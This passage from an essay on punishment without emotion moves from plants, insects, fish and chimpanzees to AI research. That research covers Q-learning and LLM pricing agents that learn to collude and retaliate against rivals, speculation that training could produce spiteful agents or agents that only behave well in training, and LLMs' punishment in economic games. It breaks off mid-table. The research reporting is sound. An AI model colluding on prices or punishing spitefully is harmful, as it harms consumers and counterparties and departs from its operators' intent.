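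The comparison with punishment looks even weaker for peas. They sanction conditionally, so a mediocre strain does worse when the plant also houses a better one, much as a seller might drop a buyer when a bigger customer comes along. Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026), in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, also found that peas act on whole nodules rather than single cells, so when good and bad strains share a nodule, the plant can't single out the bad one.

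Whether the soybean punishes depends on the definition. Oono, Muller and colleagues (2020), in *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?*, define sanctioning as the ability to influence each partner's fitness according to its contribution, and the soybean clearly does that. It also meets the broad definition of punishment, if that definition requires only that the lack of nitrogen trigger the response. It does not meet Bentham's definition, which requires an intention.

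### The biologists' definition

In 1995 the zoologists Tim Clutton-Brock and Geoffrey Parker proposed a definition of punishment that many biologists still use. In Raihani and Bshary's summary (*Punishment*, 2019), one individual cheats, which lowers its partner's payoff. The partner then accepts a temporary loss to reduce the cheat's payoff. Afterwards the cheat cooperates more with the partner, who ends up better off.

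*Cheating and punishment in cooperative animal societies* (Riehl and Frederickson, 2016) describes cheats as genotypes that gain by taking the benefits of others' contributions while avoiding the costs, so "cheating" here implies no blame. The definition of punishment doesn't mention motives either. It has the same structure as the rule for a single decision to punish, in which a loss now leads to better treatment later, but the animal doesn't have to expect the later benefit; it is enough that ancestors with the same tendency left more offspring.

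Raihani and Bshary exclude cases where the punisher only withholds benefits, because evolution can explain those easily. That rules out the soybean, which saves resources by sanctioning its bacteria. The sanction also promotes cooperation through selection, by leaving fewer idle bacteria in the next generation, rather than through deterrence, since the bacteria don't change their behavior in response.

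### Policing among bees and ants

Honeybee workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Other workers eat most of these eggs. The biologist Francis Ratnieks called this worker policing and explained it by relatedness, roughly the share of genes two animals have inherited in common.

A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 1/4. Her relatedness to another worker's sons is 3/8 if the two workers have the same father and 1/8 if they don't. If the queen has mated equally with n males, the average is 1/8 + 1/(4n), which falls below 1/4 once n is greater than 2. Honeybee queens typically mate with ten or more males, and at ten the average is 0.15. A worker therefore passes on more of her genes if the colony raises the queen's sons instead of other workers' sons, so selection can favour eating other workers' eggs even though no bee calculates relatedness.

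When a worker eats another's egg, the layer loses the benefit of laying but isn't harmed, and the worker gets a meal. This is more like confiscating stolen goods than punishing a thief. In 2002, Ratnieks and colleagues described behaviour closer to punishment in a queenless ant. When a lower-ranking female challenges the breeding female, the breeder marks her with a chemical. Other workers then seize her and hold her down, which requires them to recognise the mark but not the offence.

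### Cleaner fish that chase their partners

Cleaner fish eat parasites off larger fish, their "clients". They prefer to eat the client's mucus, but a client bitten for its mucus tends to swim away. When a male and a female clean together and the female bites the client, the male loses his meal too, and he often chases her.

In 2010, Raihani, Grutter and Bshary reproduced this in *Punishers Benefit From Third-Party Punishment in Fish*, using eight pairs and plastic plates in place of clients. The plates carried fish flakes and prawn, and the fish prefer prawn. Eating flakes stood for honest cleaning and eating prawn for biting, so the experimenters removed the plate as soon as a fish ate prawn. Males chased females more often when the females had caused the removal. When the plate came back 60 seconds later, chased females were less likely to eat prawn, and the males got more food. When a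 partition prevented the chase, the females ate prawn as much as before and the males gained nothing.

The sample was only eight pairs, but the result is fairly convincing because the partition shows that the chase itself changed the females' behaviour. *Cleaner fish are sensitive to what their partners can and cannot see* describes a later test in which the male was behind either a clear partition or an opaque one. As the title indicates, females respond to whether the male can see them, which suggests that the prospect of a chase can also deter them.

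This fits the biologists' definition well. Raihani and colleagues call it third-party punishment because it is the client who is bitten. But the male also loses food, so he is not the unharmed observer that the term usually implies. No one can say whether he is angry. The experiment shows that chasing benefits the male, which would explain the behavior whether it is an unfeeling reflex or an expression of anger.

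### Chimpanzees that punish only for themselves

Chimpanzees help to separate anger from indignation, but they are a poor example of punishment without emotion. In *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful*, Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007) gave captive chimpanzees a way to collapse a table of food that another chimpanzee could reach. According to Live Science's *The Bright Side of Spite Revealed*, chimpanzees almost never collapsed the table while they were eating from it. When a neighbour slid the table out of their reach and took the food, they collapsed it 50% of the time. Jensen described the victims as "exploding black balls of rage".

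The chimpanzees did not collapse the table merely because another chimpanzee was eating and they weren't. Jensen and colleagues contrast this with human behavior, but the difference may be smaller than they thought, because few people in Marczyk's experiment punished someone merely for getting ahead.

In *No third-party punishment in chimpanzees*, Riedl, Jensen and colleagues (2012) then tested whether chimpanzees would do the same to a thief who had robbed another chimpanzee. They did not, and National Geographic's *Unlike humans, chimpanzees only punish when they've been personally wronged* reports that they did not punish even when the victim was close kin. Riedl and colleagues suggest that third-party punishment may have evolved in the human line after it split from the chimpanzee line.

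Chimpanzees sometimes intervene in other animals' fights. *Impartial Third-Party Interventions in Captive Chimpanzees* (2012) found that only the two top males did so in one group, and that such policing was rare in three others. Stopping a fight need not penalise anyone for starting it, so this is compatible with the finding that chimpanzees don't punish those who steal from others. If both findings are right, an animal can be furious at its own losses and still not punish thefts from others, so anger alone doesn't explain why people punish on behalf of strangers.

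| Case | Does a cost follow from the act? | Does it fit the biologists' definition? | Could emotion be the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soybean and idle bacteria | Yes | No, the plant saves resources and the bacteria don't reform | No |
| Worker bee and another worker's egg | Yes, the layer loses the egg | No, the eater gets a meal and the layer need not change | Nobody knows |
| Male cleaner fish and biting female | Yes | Yes | Nobody knows |
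| Robbed chimpanzee and thief | Yes | Only if the thief steals less afterwards | Very probably |

### Penalties by rule

A speed camera photographs a number plate, a computer looks up the owner, and a fine arrives by post. Nobody has to be angry with the driver. The system also fines people who are about to give up driving for good, whom a calculating punisher might let off, so the rule can serve as a commitment device.

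Punishment may even work better when nobody takes the offence personally. Raihani and Bshary note that punishment often provokes retaliation, and suggest it might restore cooperation better under institutions that give the punisher no stake in getting ahead of the offender. The camera doesn't fit the biologists' definition, since it wasn't harmed and can't benefit later. But it does impose a cost because of an act, and the legislators who installed it intended that cost.

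An impersonal penalty can also go wrong. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents often collected their children after closing time. The contract set no penalty for this. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for arriving ten or more minutes late, and dropped it twelve weeks later.

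Before the fine, these six centres averaged 8 late arrivals a week. The average was about 16 while the fine applied and almost 19 in the four weeks after it ended. In the four centres that never had a fine, the average fell from 10 to about 8. Gneezy and Rustichini's 1998 draft of *A Fine is a Price* includes a seventh fined centre, where lateness did not rise. The published version omits two centres, presumably including this one, because their records were incomplete. With the seventh centre included, average lateness still nearly doubled, from about 8 to 15.

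"A Fine Is a Price" suggests that parents came to treat the fine as a price. They had felt that they shouldn't take advantage of a teacher's kindness, but once lateness cost 10 shekels, they could pay to be late as often as they liked without feeling guilty. If so, a penalty without reproach can remove a restraint that unspoken disapproval had maintained. This lends some support to the idea that condemnation affects how well a penalty works.

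But Gneezy and Rustichini offer another explanation that doesn't involve guilt. Parents didn't know what would happen if they were late too often, and a strict owner might have expelled their child. An owner who charged 10 shekels revealed that she was lenient, much as a chain store that shares its market with one new competitor reveals that it won't fight others. This more easily explains why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, because parents still knew the owner was lenient. The price explanation needs the extra assumption that something once for sale remains a commodity. Gneezy and Rustichini concluded that their data could not rule out either explanation.

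They also thought a large enough fine would have worked. When a French city fined parents who came late to its municipal centres, lateness did not rise as it had in Haifa. The city had involved parents in the decision and justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused staff. But it also made the fine proportional to the delay and to the parents' income, and kept exclusion as a last resort. Either the moral message or the stronger threat could explain the difference.

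### Where the planning happened

Soybeans and speed cameras show that a penalty can work without any feeling in whatever imposes it, but not that it can work without something else filling the role of anger. In the soybean, a response to low nitrogen picks out the nodule and restricts it, and in traffic enforcement a written rule picks out the driver and makes the fine automatic. Calling the plant's response an emotion-like state would explain very little, because by that standard a thermostat would have one too.

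These cases also don't show that an unemotional agent would decide to punish. The soybean never compared the results of feeding an idle nodule and cutting it off. Natural selection did the equivalent over many generations, because plants that wasted less on idle bacteria tended to leave more offspring. People designed traffic fines, and some of them may have been angry about dangerous driving.

An AI agent that suspends every customer who misses a payment, because its operator wrote that rule, would be like the camera. It would need no anger, but it would not show whether a machine can come to punish by itself. To show that, an artificial learner would have to learn that penalties benefit it, without anyone having built them in.

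## Learning algorithms that discover punishment

Economists have come close to running that test with pricing software. They built simulated sellers with profit as their only goal and no rule about retaliation, and let them learn by trial and error. The sellers settled on high prices, and when the researchers forced one to undercut its rival, the rival cut its price too. Whether that response counts as punishment is now disputed.

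### How a program learns to set prices

The programs used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). A Q-learner keeps a table with a row for every situation it can be in and a column for every action it can take. Each entry is an estimate of how much it will earn in total, with later earnings discounted, if it takes that action in that situation and acts well afterwards. Learning repeats four steps:

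1. Find the row for the current situation.
2. Take the action with the highest entry, or now and then a random action to see what happens.
3. Record the profit and the new situation.
4. Adjust the entry for the action just taken.

The adjustment follows the rule

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + δ × highest entry in the new row),

where α is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and δ is the discount factor.

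Suppose the entry for undercutting a rival is 6. The program undercuts and earns 0.4, a good profit for one round, but low prices usually follow, so the highest entry in the next situation is only 5. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the entry for undercutting falls to 0.85 × 6 + 0.15 × (0.4 + 0.95 × 5), or about 5.87. After enough rounds like this, some other price has a higher entry and the program stops undercutting. It can learn to retaliate in the same way, if low prices earn more than high ones in the rows where the rival has just undercut.

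### Two sellers and a forced price cut

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) put two Q-learners in a simulated market. Each sold a product that cost 1 to make, and buyers could choose either product or neither. In every round, both sellers picked one of 15 prices at the same time. Sellers who cared only about the current round would have charged about 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both products about 1.93.

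A program's situation consisted only of the two prices from the previous round, which makes 15 × 15 = 225 situations and a table of 3,375 entries. The programs could not communicate and started with no knowledge of the market. At first they chose prices almost entirely at random, and the random choices slowly died out. A session ended once neither program's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 rounds.

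Over 1,000 sessions, the sellers' average profit ended up 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. High prices alone don't show collusion, since programs that had learned badly might also overcharge. So once the programs had settled on their strategies, the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for a single round, to the level that would earn it the most in that round, and then let both programs carry on.

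The other seller cut its price in the next round. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54, a cut of 13%, whether the original cut had been large or small. The seller that had been forced to cheat also kept its price low, and the two then raised their prices back together, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lost money overall in more than 95% of cases. For price cuts of various sizes, Calvano and colleagues put the loss at about 3 to 4% of the cheating seller's discounted profits.

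The researchers never saw the grim trigger strategy, in which one defection ends cooperation for good. They attribute this to the random prices the programs were still trying while they learned. A program using grim trigger would soon have encountered a random price cut and been stuck with low profits, so the programs learned to start cooperating again. Game theory also supports forgiving penalties, but these programs learned to use them without anyone working out the strategy for them.

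The results also depended on the weight given to future profits, δ, roughly as the theory predicts. When the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, not much above the 12% that could arise from the spacing of the 15 prices alone. The gain rose slightly again at still lower values, which the researchers attributed to a side effect on learning. Programs that had no memory of past prices, and therefore could not punish, also gained little.

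If this is punishment, it is a very clear case of punishment without emotion. Nobody programmed the response or told the sellers to keep prices high, and a table of 3,375 numbers could not plausibly contain anger or even the idea of an offence. Unlike the soybean's sanctions, the response did not need generations of natural selection, because a single program learned it from its own experience.

### Punishment or just a way back to high prices?

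The programs learned very slowly, needing about 850,000 rounds to settle with middling settings. That would take eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. A firm could train its software in a simulation first, but when the researchers gave each trained program a new partner that had learned elsewhere, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. With further learning, it recovered in less than a tenth of the original time.

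The result also depends on the setup. The profit gain fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. When another seller entered and left the market at random, the gain fell below 60%, penalties became mild, and cutting prices was profitable in a sizeable share of cases.

Other work suggests that Q-learners can arrive at quite different penalties. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, their final strategies amount to grim trigger, which Calvano and colleagues never observed. The proof shows that this outcome is possible but not how often it occurs. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), an experiment, the algorithm converges to a rule that punishes a price cut for one round and then forgives it.

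A more basic objection is that the price war may not be a punishment. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) describes several studies that raise this objection. Epivent and Lambin found that the same price war follows when a seller raises its price. Den Boer and colleagues showed that strategies that aren't in equilibrium and don't reward or punish can still produce the pattern Calvano and colleagues saw. Banchio and Mantegazza described how two programs that learn side by side can keep prices high without punishment, because their errors in estimating the value of each price become correlated.

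Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then repeated the original experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs. They stopped all learning before testing, so that they would measure only what the programs had already learned. The price war appeared as before, and the one-round cut lost money in 92% of pairs. Their further tests are harder to square with punishment:

- **A price rise.** They forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, which helps its rival. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs the rival responded by dropping its price, on average from 1.78 to about 1.51.
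- **Other starting points.** In 914 pairs, every one of the 225 situations led back to the same prices or the same repeating cycle of prices. The return to high prices after a cut therefore told them nothing special about cuts.
- **A real punisher.** They paired each program with a scripted grim-trigger seller that began by cooperating. Within four rounds, 77% of the programs undercut it and set off a permanent price war.
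- **A better way to cheat.** They calculated the most profitable plan against each program's fixed strategy, allowing for its reactions. Following that plan would have raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5% on average.
- **A new partner.** With learning switched off, new pairs lost 80% of the price increase that the original pairs had achieved.

The last two results are the strongest evidence that punishment didn't keep prices high, since the penalty failed to deter the most profitable way of cheating. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stayed high because the programs had stopped experimenting and never tried the profitable plans. They also wrote two simple punishing strategies by hand, one forgiving and one grim, and both fit in a table the same size as the programs' own. The programs could therefore have represented a proper rule for punishing, but they didn't learn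 one.

Calvano and colleagues reported that about half their pairs were in equilibrium, with neither seller able to gain by changing strategy. In the new experiment, only one pair was. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe the two findings are compatible because they read the earlier test as allowing only one departure at a time, rather than a whole plan. Training length also matters. When they retrained five pairs under a stopping rule like the original one, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%.

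Calvano and colleagues had also noticed that, in 92% of sessions, every situation led back to the long-run prices, but they took this to mean that the programs reliably restart cooperation. They also point out that after a small price cut, both sellers go on to set prices below that first cut. It isn't obvious why a system that was merely drifting back to its long-run prices would do this. This suggests punishment, but with 225 situations and no rule about the route back, prices could also pass through a low period without it.

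*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) gives the original interpretation some support. It finds reward and punishment in every simulation that reached equilibrium, although the harshness of the punishment varies. In about 20% of the simulations in which cheating paid, the algorithms also punished it, but too weakly to deter it. The paper tests the same simple price cut as Calvano and colleagues, however, so it leaves open the question of better plans.

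The programs clearly learned a response that hurts a rival and makes the crudest form of cheating unprofitable. That might meet the broad definition of punishment, since one seller loses money because of what it did. It is much less clear that they learned instrumental punishment. A program that punished to deter undercutting would have little reason to start a price war over a price rise that helped it, and it would probably keep using the same methods against a new rival.

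### Pricing by language models

Language models don't need hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, because they have already been trained on a great deal of text about markets. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put OpenAI's GPT-4 into nearly the same market. Two agents each set a price in each of 300 rounds. Each agent could see the prices, its own sales and its own profits from the last 100 rounds, along with the plans it had written in the previous round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they didn't mention colluding, retaliating or avoiding price wars.

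The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and how far above depended on a few words in the instructions. One version repeated that the agent shouldn't do anything to undermine profitability, while the other mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Prices were much higher with the first version, and total profits came close to the monopoly level, even though agents given that version also answered, when asked, that lower prices sell more.

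To find out why, the researchers searched the agents' written plans. Of 88,419 sentences, only 239 mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one. A model's explanation of itself may have little to do with what it does, so they tested whether the plans affected prices. They went back to earlier points in the finished runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup (the gap between the monopoly price and the cost). Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. The researchers also had to erase some of the agent's other notes, but that can't explain both results, because the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions.

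The evidence that the agents actually punish is weaker. Fish and colleagues estimated how each agent's price responded to its rival's previous price. With the first version of the instructions, an agent responded to a price cut of 10 cents by charging about 1 cent less in the next round, and part of that reduction lasted into later rounds. With the second version, it charged about a fifth of a cent less. The researchers describe this as consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments. But a seller that only wants its customers back also lowers its price when a competitor does, and a reduction of 1 cent is probably too small to deter many competitors. The agents seem to have been more inclined to avoid a price war than to start one.

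This caution matters when the other agent doesn't share it. In a further experiment, an agent with the first version of the instructions competed against one with the second. The first, more cautious agent set lower prices than it did against an agent with the same instructions as its own, but it still charged more than its rival and earned less. Both made more than the competitive profit.

More recent work has found the high prices again in some cases but not all. Fish and colleagues report that their main results hold for GPT-5.2, a much later model. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The first version of the instructions again produced higher prices than the second, which led to an average price below the competitive level. Garra also tried to bring prices down. Warning the agents in their instructions helped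 somewhat, charging them the damages a court might be expected to award brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding a third seller worked best. So penalties that change an agent's payoffs can influence a language model that sets prices, whether or not the model itself punishes anyone.

Patience also affected prices in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), where patient agents running on one commercial model raised prices by 57%, while short-sighted agents lowered them by 29%. Game theory would predict this if the threat of later losses were keeping prices up. The result doesn't establish that the agents would carry out such a threat.

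*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier work on language models in general. Researchers had inferred punishment from patterns in prices or from what the agents wrote. But high prices can't show whether two sellers are a cartel, because that depends on how the second would respond if the first undercut it, and whether the response would make undercutting unprofitable.

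### Agents that learn to enforce rules

In pricing games, the sellers who retaliate have lost business themselves. In two projects on simulated societies, agents learn to enforce rules on one another, which is closer to third-party punishment.

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster et al., 2022) studied agents that had to learn not to eat a poisonous berry. The poison acted after a delay, which made it hard for an agent to connect the harm with the berry. Agents learned to avoid the berry better when eating it was taboo and others punished those who did. Adding a second taboo, against a harmless berry, improved the group's results further. The extra rule gave agents more practice at enforcement, which helped because agents learned to obey rules only once others had learned to enforce them.

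The agents learned how to punish, but the researchers had chosen the taboos. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings* (Vinitsky et al., 2023), agents also learned the content of the rules. Each agent could observe every sanction in the group and learned from them which behaviour the others disapproved of. The designers gave the agents a motive to punish in line with the group. Social norms emerged, and Vinitsky and colleagues studied when these helped the group.

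An agent of this kind would punish partly because its designers gave it a motive to. It still needs no anger, but it differs from a program that discovers for itself that punishing is to its advantage. Agents that learn norms from one another's sanctions could also end up enforcing a rule that does nobody any good, like the silly rule, and they could tell it from a useful one only by its results.

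### When a strategy becomes a wish to harm

A program that retaliates because retaliation has been profitable is not spiteful. A Q-learner that is still learning will update its value estimates and stop retaliating once low prices are no longer profitable after a rival's undercut. If its owner has switched learning off, it will keep retaliating, as if by habit. A spiteful agent would accept a loss to harm the other side, and if one way of doing harm stopped working, it would look for another.

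In 2023, Macé and colleagues suggested four ways training might produce such an agent. They presented these as possibilities to investigate and reported no experiment in which any of them occurred.

**Spite as a commitment device.** An agent known to enjoy revenge may get better treatment, just as the hot-tempered shop owner frightens off competitors. If training rewards agents for how well others treat them, it might favour agents that really value revenge. Economists have built models in which preferences evolve this way. The effect is strongest in games like chicken, where a driver gains more by swerving the more likely the other is to keep going. But Macé and colleagues note that in these models the effect disappears if the other players can't observe an agent's preferences. Preferences in a neural network would presumably be hard to observe.

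Training agents on relative scores might make them spiteful. Suppose a training scheme keeps whichever of two agents scores higher. One agent has 10 points and the other has 12. If the first gives up 1 point to destroy 4 of the other's, it wins 9 to 8 and survives. If the scheme selected agents by their own scores alone, the same move would waste a point. An agent trained on many contests of the first kind might come to value other agents' losses for their own sake, or it might learn to cause them only when that wins the contest.

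**Spite by imitation.** A system trained to copy people who retaliate at a loss could acquire their preference for revenge, or it could learn to reproduce the behaviour without the preference. (Language models learn largely from human text, which makes this route the most relevant to them.)

**Spite through faulty generalisation.** A system might learn something sensible in training and apply it too broadly elsewhere. Macé and colleagues think human vengeance could be an example. The urge to retaliate probably exists because it deterred people. But a review they cite suggests that people taking revenge pay little attention to deterrence, and they sometimes go much further than deterrence requires.

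Their most interesting example of this combines learning with grim trigger. Suppose several agents train together, and each learns to cooperate because the others would punish it forever if it defected. The threat works, so nobody defects and the punishment never takes place in training. As a result, no agent loses anything by threatening a punishment that is far too harsh.

Two agents may both cooperate even though one would punish a defection for two rounds and the other would punish it forever. If no one defects during training, they earn the same, so training does not favor the milder one, even if the other's punishment would be much more harmful than a price war. The difference appears after deployment, when a partner makes a mistake.

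Inferring a wish to harm from a harsh policy requires a further assumption. Macé and colleagues suggest that training might find a simple preference for punishing defectors more easily than a careful calculation of when punishment helps. This is plausible, but it is a conjecture added to a toy example.

The pricing experiments give some indirect evidence about the first step. Calvano and colleagues' programs kept trying random prices for a long time, so defections happened in training, and grim trigger did not survive. Experimentation may therefore protect against needlessly harsh penalties. But as it dies out, training concentrates on the few situations that still come up. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that entries for other situations often stayed near their starting values or reflected a handful of tries. Such a program's response to an unusual provocation is therefore close to accidental.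 It could be cruel or harmless, so this evidence supports the worry about untested behaviour more than the worry about spite.

### Training against spite

Macé and colleagues propose changing both the scoring and the material that developers use in training. The table matches their proposals to the routes and lists the evidence for each route.

| Route | Proposed change | Evidence for the route |
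|---|---|---|
| Commitment device | Leave out games that resemble chicken | Economic models of evolving preferences |
| Relative reward | Score agents on their own results, replace contests that only one side can win, and reward agents for benefiting others | Harming a rival can win such contests, but nobody has shown here that a lasting wish to harm results |
| Imitation | Tell human demonstrators how to behave in conflicts, and filter out spiteful examples | People do retaliate at a loss |
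| Faulty generalisation | Search for situations that provoke conflict, and penalise spiteful responses | Comparison with human revenge, and the grim-trigger example |

The last change directly addresses the grim-trigger problem. If developers make other agents defect during training, an agent has to carry out its penalty, and training can then account for the resulting losses. Someone still has to decide which penalties are excessive, because Macé and colleagues want agents to punish in some cases.

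Whether these changes would last is also uncertain. Macé and colleagues are mostly concerned with systems that don't end up with the goals their developers intended. If motives that form early in training shape a system's final goals, removing spite early might help, but only if developers can predict which motives will form and how they will later change. If early motives leave no trace, changing the scoring might still work, provided the system adopts the goal it is scored on and doesn't merely behave well during training. Macé and colleagues don't claim to know which of these is closer to the truth. They continue to work on the problem partly because some of the changes may take little effort.

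Macé and colleagues also take seriously the worry that an agent without spite is easier to exploit, because other agents who know it takes no pleasure in revenge may offer it worse terms. They expect this effect to be small, since the other agents may not be able to tell how spiteful it is, or may have committed to a policy before they could find out. And if reducing spite matters mainly for systems whose goals have already gone wrong, weakening those systems in negotiations does little harm. Overall, they consider reducing spite only moderately more likely to do good than harm.

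The worry and the commitment-device route both depend on others being able to observe an agent's preferences. If they can't, a spiteful preference gives the agent no advantage in negotiations, and the agent loses nothing by giving it up. If they can, both effects could be real.

An agent without spite can still punish. The cautious pricing agent earned less than its rival, but it could have responded more strongly to undercutting without wanting anyone to suffer. A lack of spite is a disadvantage mainly in a last or only encounter, where a deposit or a binding contract could often make up for it.

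## How language models punish in economic games

Researchers have tested language models in the same games that economists use to study people, in which players can spend their own tokens to take tokens from others. Most of the models punished in some version of these games, but it is hard to say why, and most of the models tested are now old.

If a model punishes to deter, it should target the players who contribute least, punish more when there are later rounds to influence, and stop when punishing doesn't work. If it copies people, or textbook descriptions of people, it should punish roughly where people do, even after an experimenter has changed the payoffs so that punishing no longer makes sense. Much of the evidence fits neither pattern.

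### GPT-4 and the opponent that defected once

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 and several other models play the prisoner's dilemma. The journal received the paper in December 2023, so the models date from 2023 or earlier. Each player got 8 points per round if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the other got nothing. The researchers told the models in the prompt that there would be ten rounds.

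GPT-4 played ten rounds against a simple script that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the rest. It cooperated in every round with a script that always cooperated and with a copy of itself. A player using grim trigger would behave the same way.

But GPT-4 gained points by retaliating. It earned 90 points by defecting against an opponent that had gone back to cooperating, and would have earned 72 by forgiving it after the first round, so a model that was only maximizing points would have done the same.

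To check whether the wording was responsible, the researchers changed the order and names of the options, the currency, the cover story and the number of rounds, but GPT-4 remained unforgiving in nearly all versions. When they told it in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round, including the first, before the other player had done anything to punish. This suggests that it was trying to maximise its points. But against the script that always cooperated, GPT-4 cooperated even in the tenth and final round, when a player interested only in points would have defected because no rounds followed.

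GPT-4 started cooperating again after another player defected when the researchers told it that players sometimes make mistakes. People given the same hint do this too. In a game with a known last round, the hint doesn't make defecting less profitable, so GPT-4 was probably responding to what such a remark usually means in human conversation. That looks more like imitation than deterrence.

*Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that three other models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, were more inclined than people to cooperate in repeated dilemmas.

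### Apologies and compensation

Some newer models have played a shorter version of the game. Between August and October 2026, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3, pairing each with a copy of itself (*From Apology to Action*, 2026). The researchers told both agents what had supposedly happened in the previous round. In the cases relevant here, they said that one agent had defected without a penalty, while the other had cooperated and received a penalty of 10.

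Each agent could then apologise. In one experiment, an agent that apologised could also take over some of the other's penalty as compensation. Both agents then chose a final move. The last two columns of the table cover fewer trials because that analysis treats only one of the two agents as the offender.

| Model | Exploited agent defected next | Offender paid compensation | Exploited agent cooperated after being compensated |
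|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 59 of 60 | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39 of 60 | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 of 60 | 14 of 30 | 6 of 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 60 | 29 of 30 | 29 of 29 |

Gemini agents came closest to a sensible policy of deterrence. When the offender paid, it handed over 5 points on average, enough to leave the two level, and the exploited agent always went back to cooperating. In the other 22 trials, the offender apologised without paying, and the exploited agent defected in 18. An offender who faces such a partner gains less by offending and has a way to make amends. One Gemini agent also threatened a defector, writing that if it kept defecting, "I will have to switch to OptionA", the defecting option.

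Still, the models chose when to compensate, so the trials with and without payment may have differed in other ways, and eight trials is a small sample. Defecting after being exploited is also self-defence. In the standard version of the game, an agent that expects another defection faces a penalty of 6 if it defects and 10 if it cooperates. Its next move alone can't show whether it wanted to punish the offender or only to avoid being exploited again.

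Some of the agents may not have meant to retaliate. In 30 trials, Mistral agents that had just been exploited apologised for their own choice, wrote about rebuilding cooperation, and proposed that both players pick the option that meant defection. They then picked it themselves. Claude agents also sometimes described defecting as cooperating. If a model has confused the two options, its defection is very weak evidence of punishment.

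### Groups that could reward or punish

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can penalise the other only by refusing to cooperate. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) separated penalising from refusing to cooperate by using a public goods game with a second stage. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, each agent first joined either a group that allowed sanctions or one that didn't. It then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into the group's pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the members.

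Members of the sanctioning group had 20 extra tokens, which they could keep or spend to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from the recipient. The instructions gave the agents these rules but no goal.

The table compares the models with people who played the game that the researchers adapted. Free-riders here are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

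| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Punishment for each unit of reward | Free-riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 1.66 | Not given |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0.05 | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0.50 | 0% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 | 69% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 0.22 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0.71 | 0% |
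| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 0.88 | 30% |

People in the original experiment spent more on punishment than on rewards. None of the models did, and GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama hardly punished at all. This may be because none of their agents free-rode, although GPT-4o's agents contributed fewer than 15 tokens nearly half the time, so a strict enforcer would still have had reason to punish them. These three models did not copy the human participants or rely on penalties to keep contributions up.

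The last five rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Some of them free-rode heavily, and most punished more, relative to rewards, than the three mild models did.

The ratio doesn't measure how much harm the punishment did, but the payoffs give an idea of it. Each agent ends a round with 40 tokens if nobody contributes or uses sanctions. Each contributed token adds 0.6 for the group, so without sanctions the high-reasoning o3-mini agents should have averaged about 47.5. They averaged 36.95. Rewards only move tokens between agents, so punishment, which destroys four tokens for every one spent, must account for the missing 10 or so. These agents would have earned more if none of them had contributed or used sanctions. For GPT-4o, the expected average without sanctions is 48.2, very close to the 48.07 it earned.

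Punishment by o3-mini was expensive, and if it was meant to deter free-riding, it failed with the 30% of agents that free-rode anyway. Deterrence was harder, however, because the researchers shuffled the agents' identifiers every round, so no agent could track a particular offender or see whether a penalty had changed its behavior. Penalties could still have discouraged free-riding across the group, because every agent saw the anonymous record.

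### Does reasoning make models less punitive?

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) concluded that it does. Li and Shirado compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same companies in single-round games, running 100 trials per model in each game. In one game, the model could pay to punish a player who had failed to cooperate with it. In another, it could pay, as an onlooker, to punish a player who had failed to cooperate with someone else.

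| Ordinary model and reasoning model | Punished as the victim | Punished as an onlooker |
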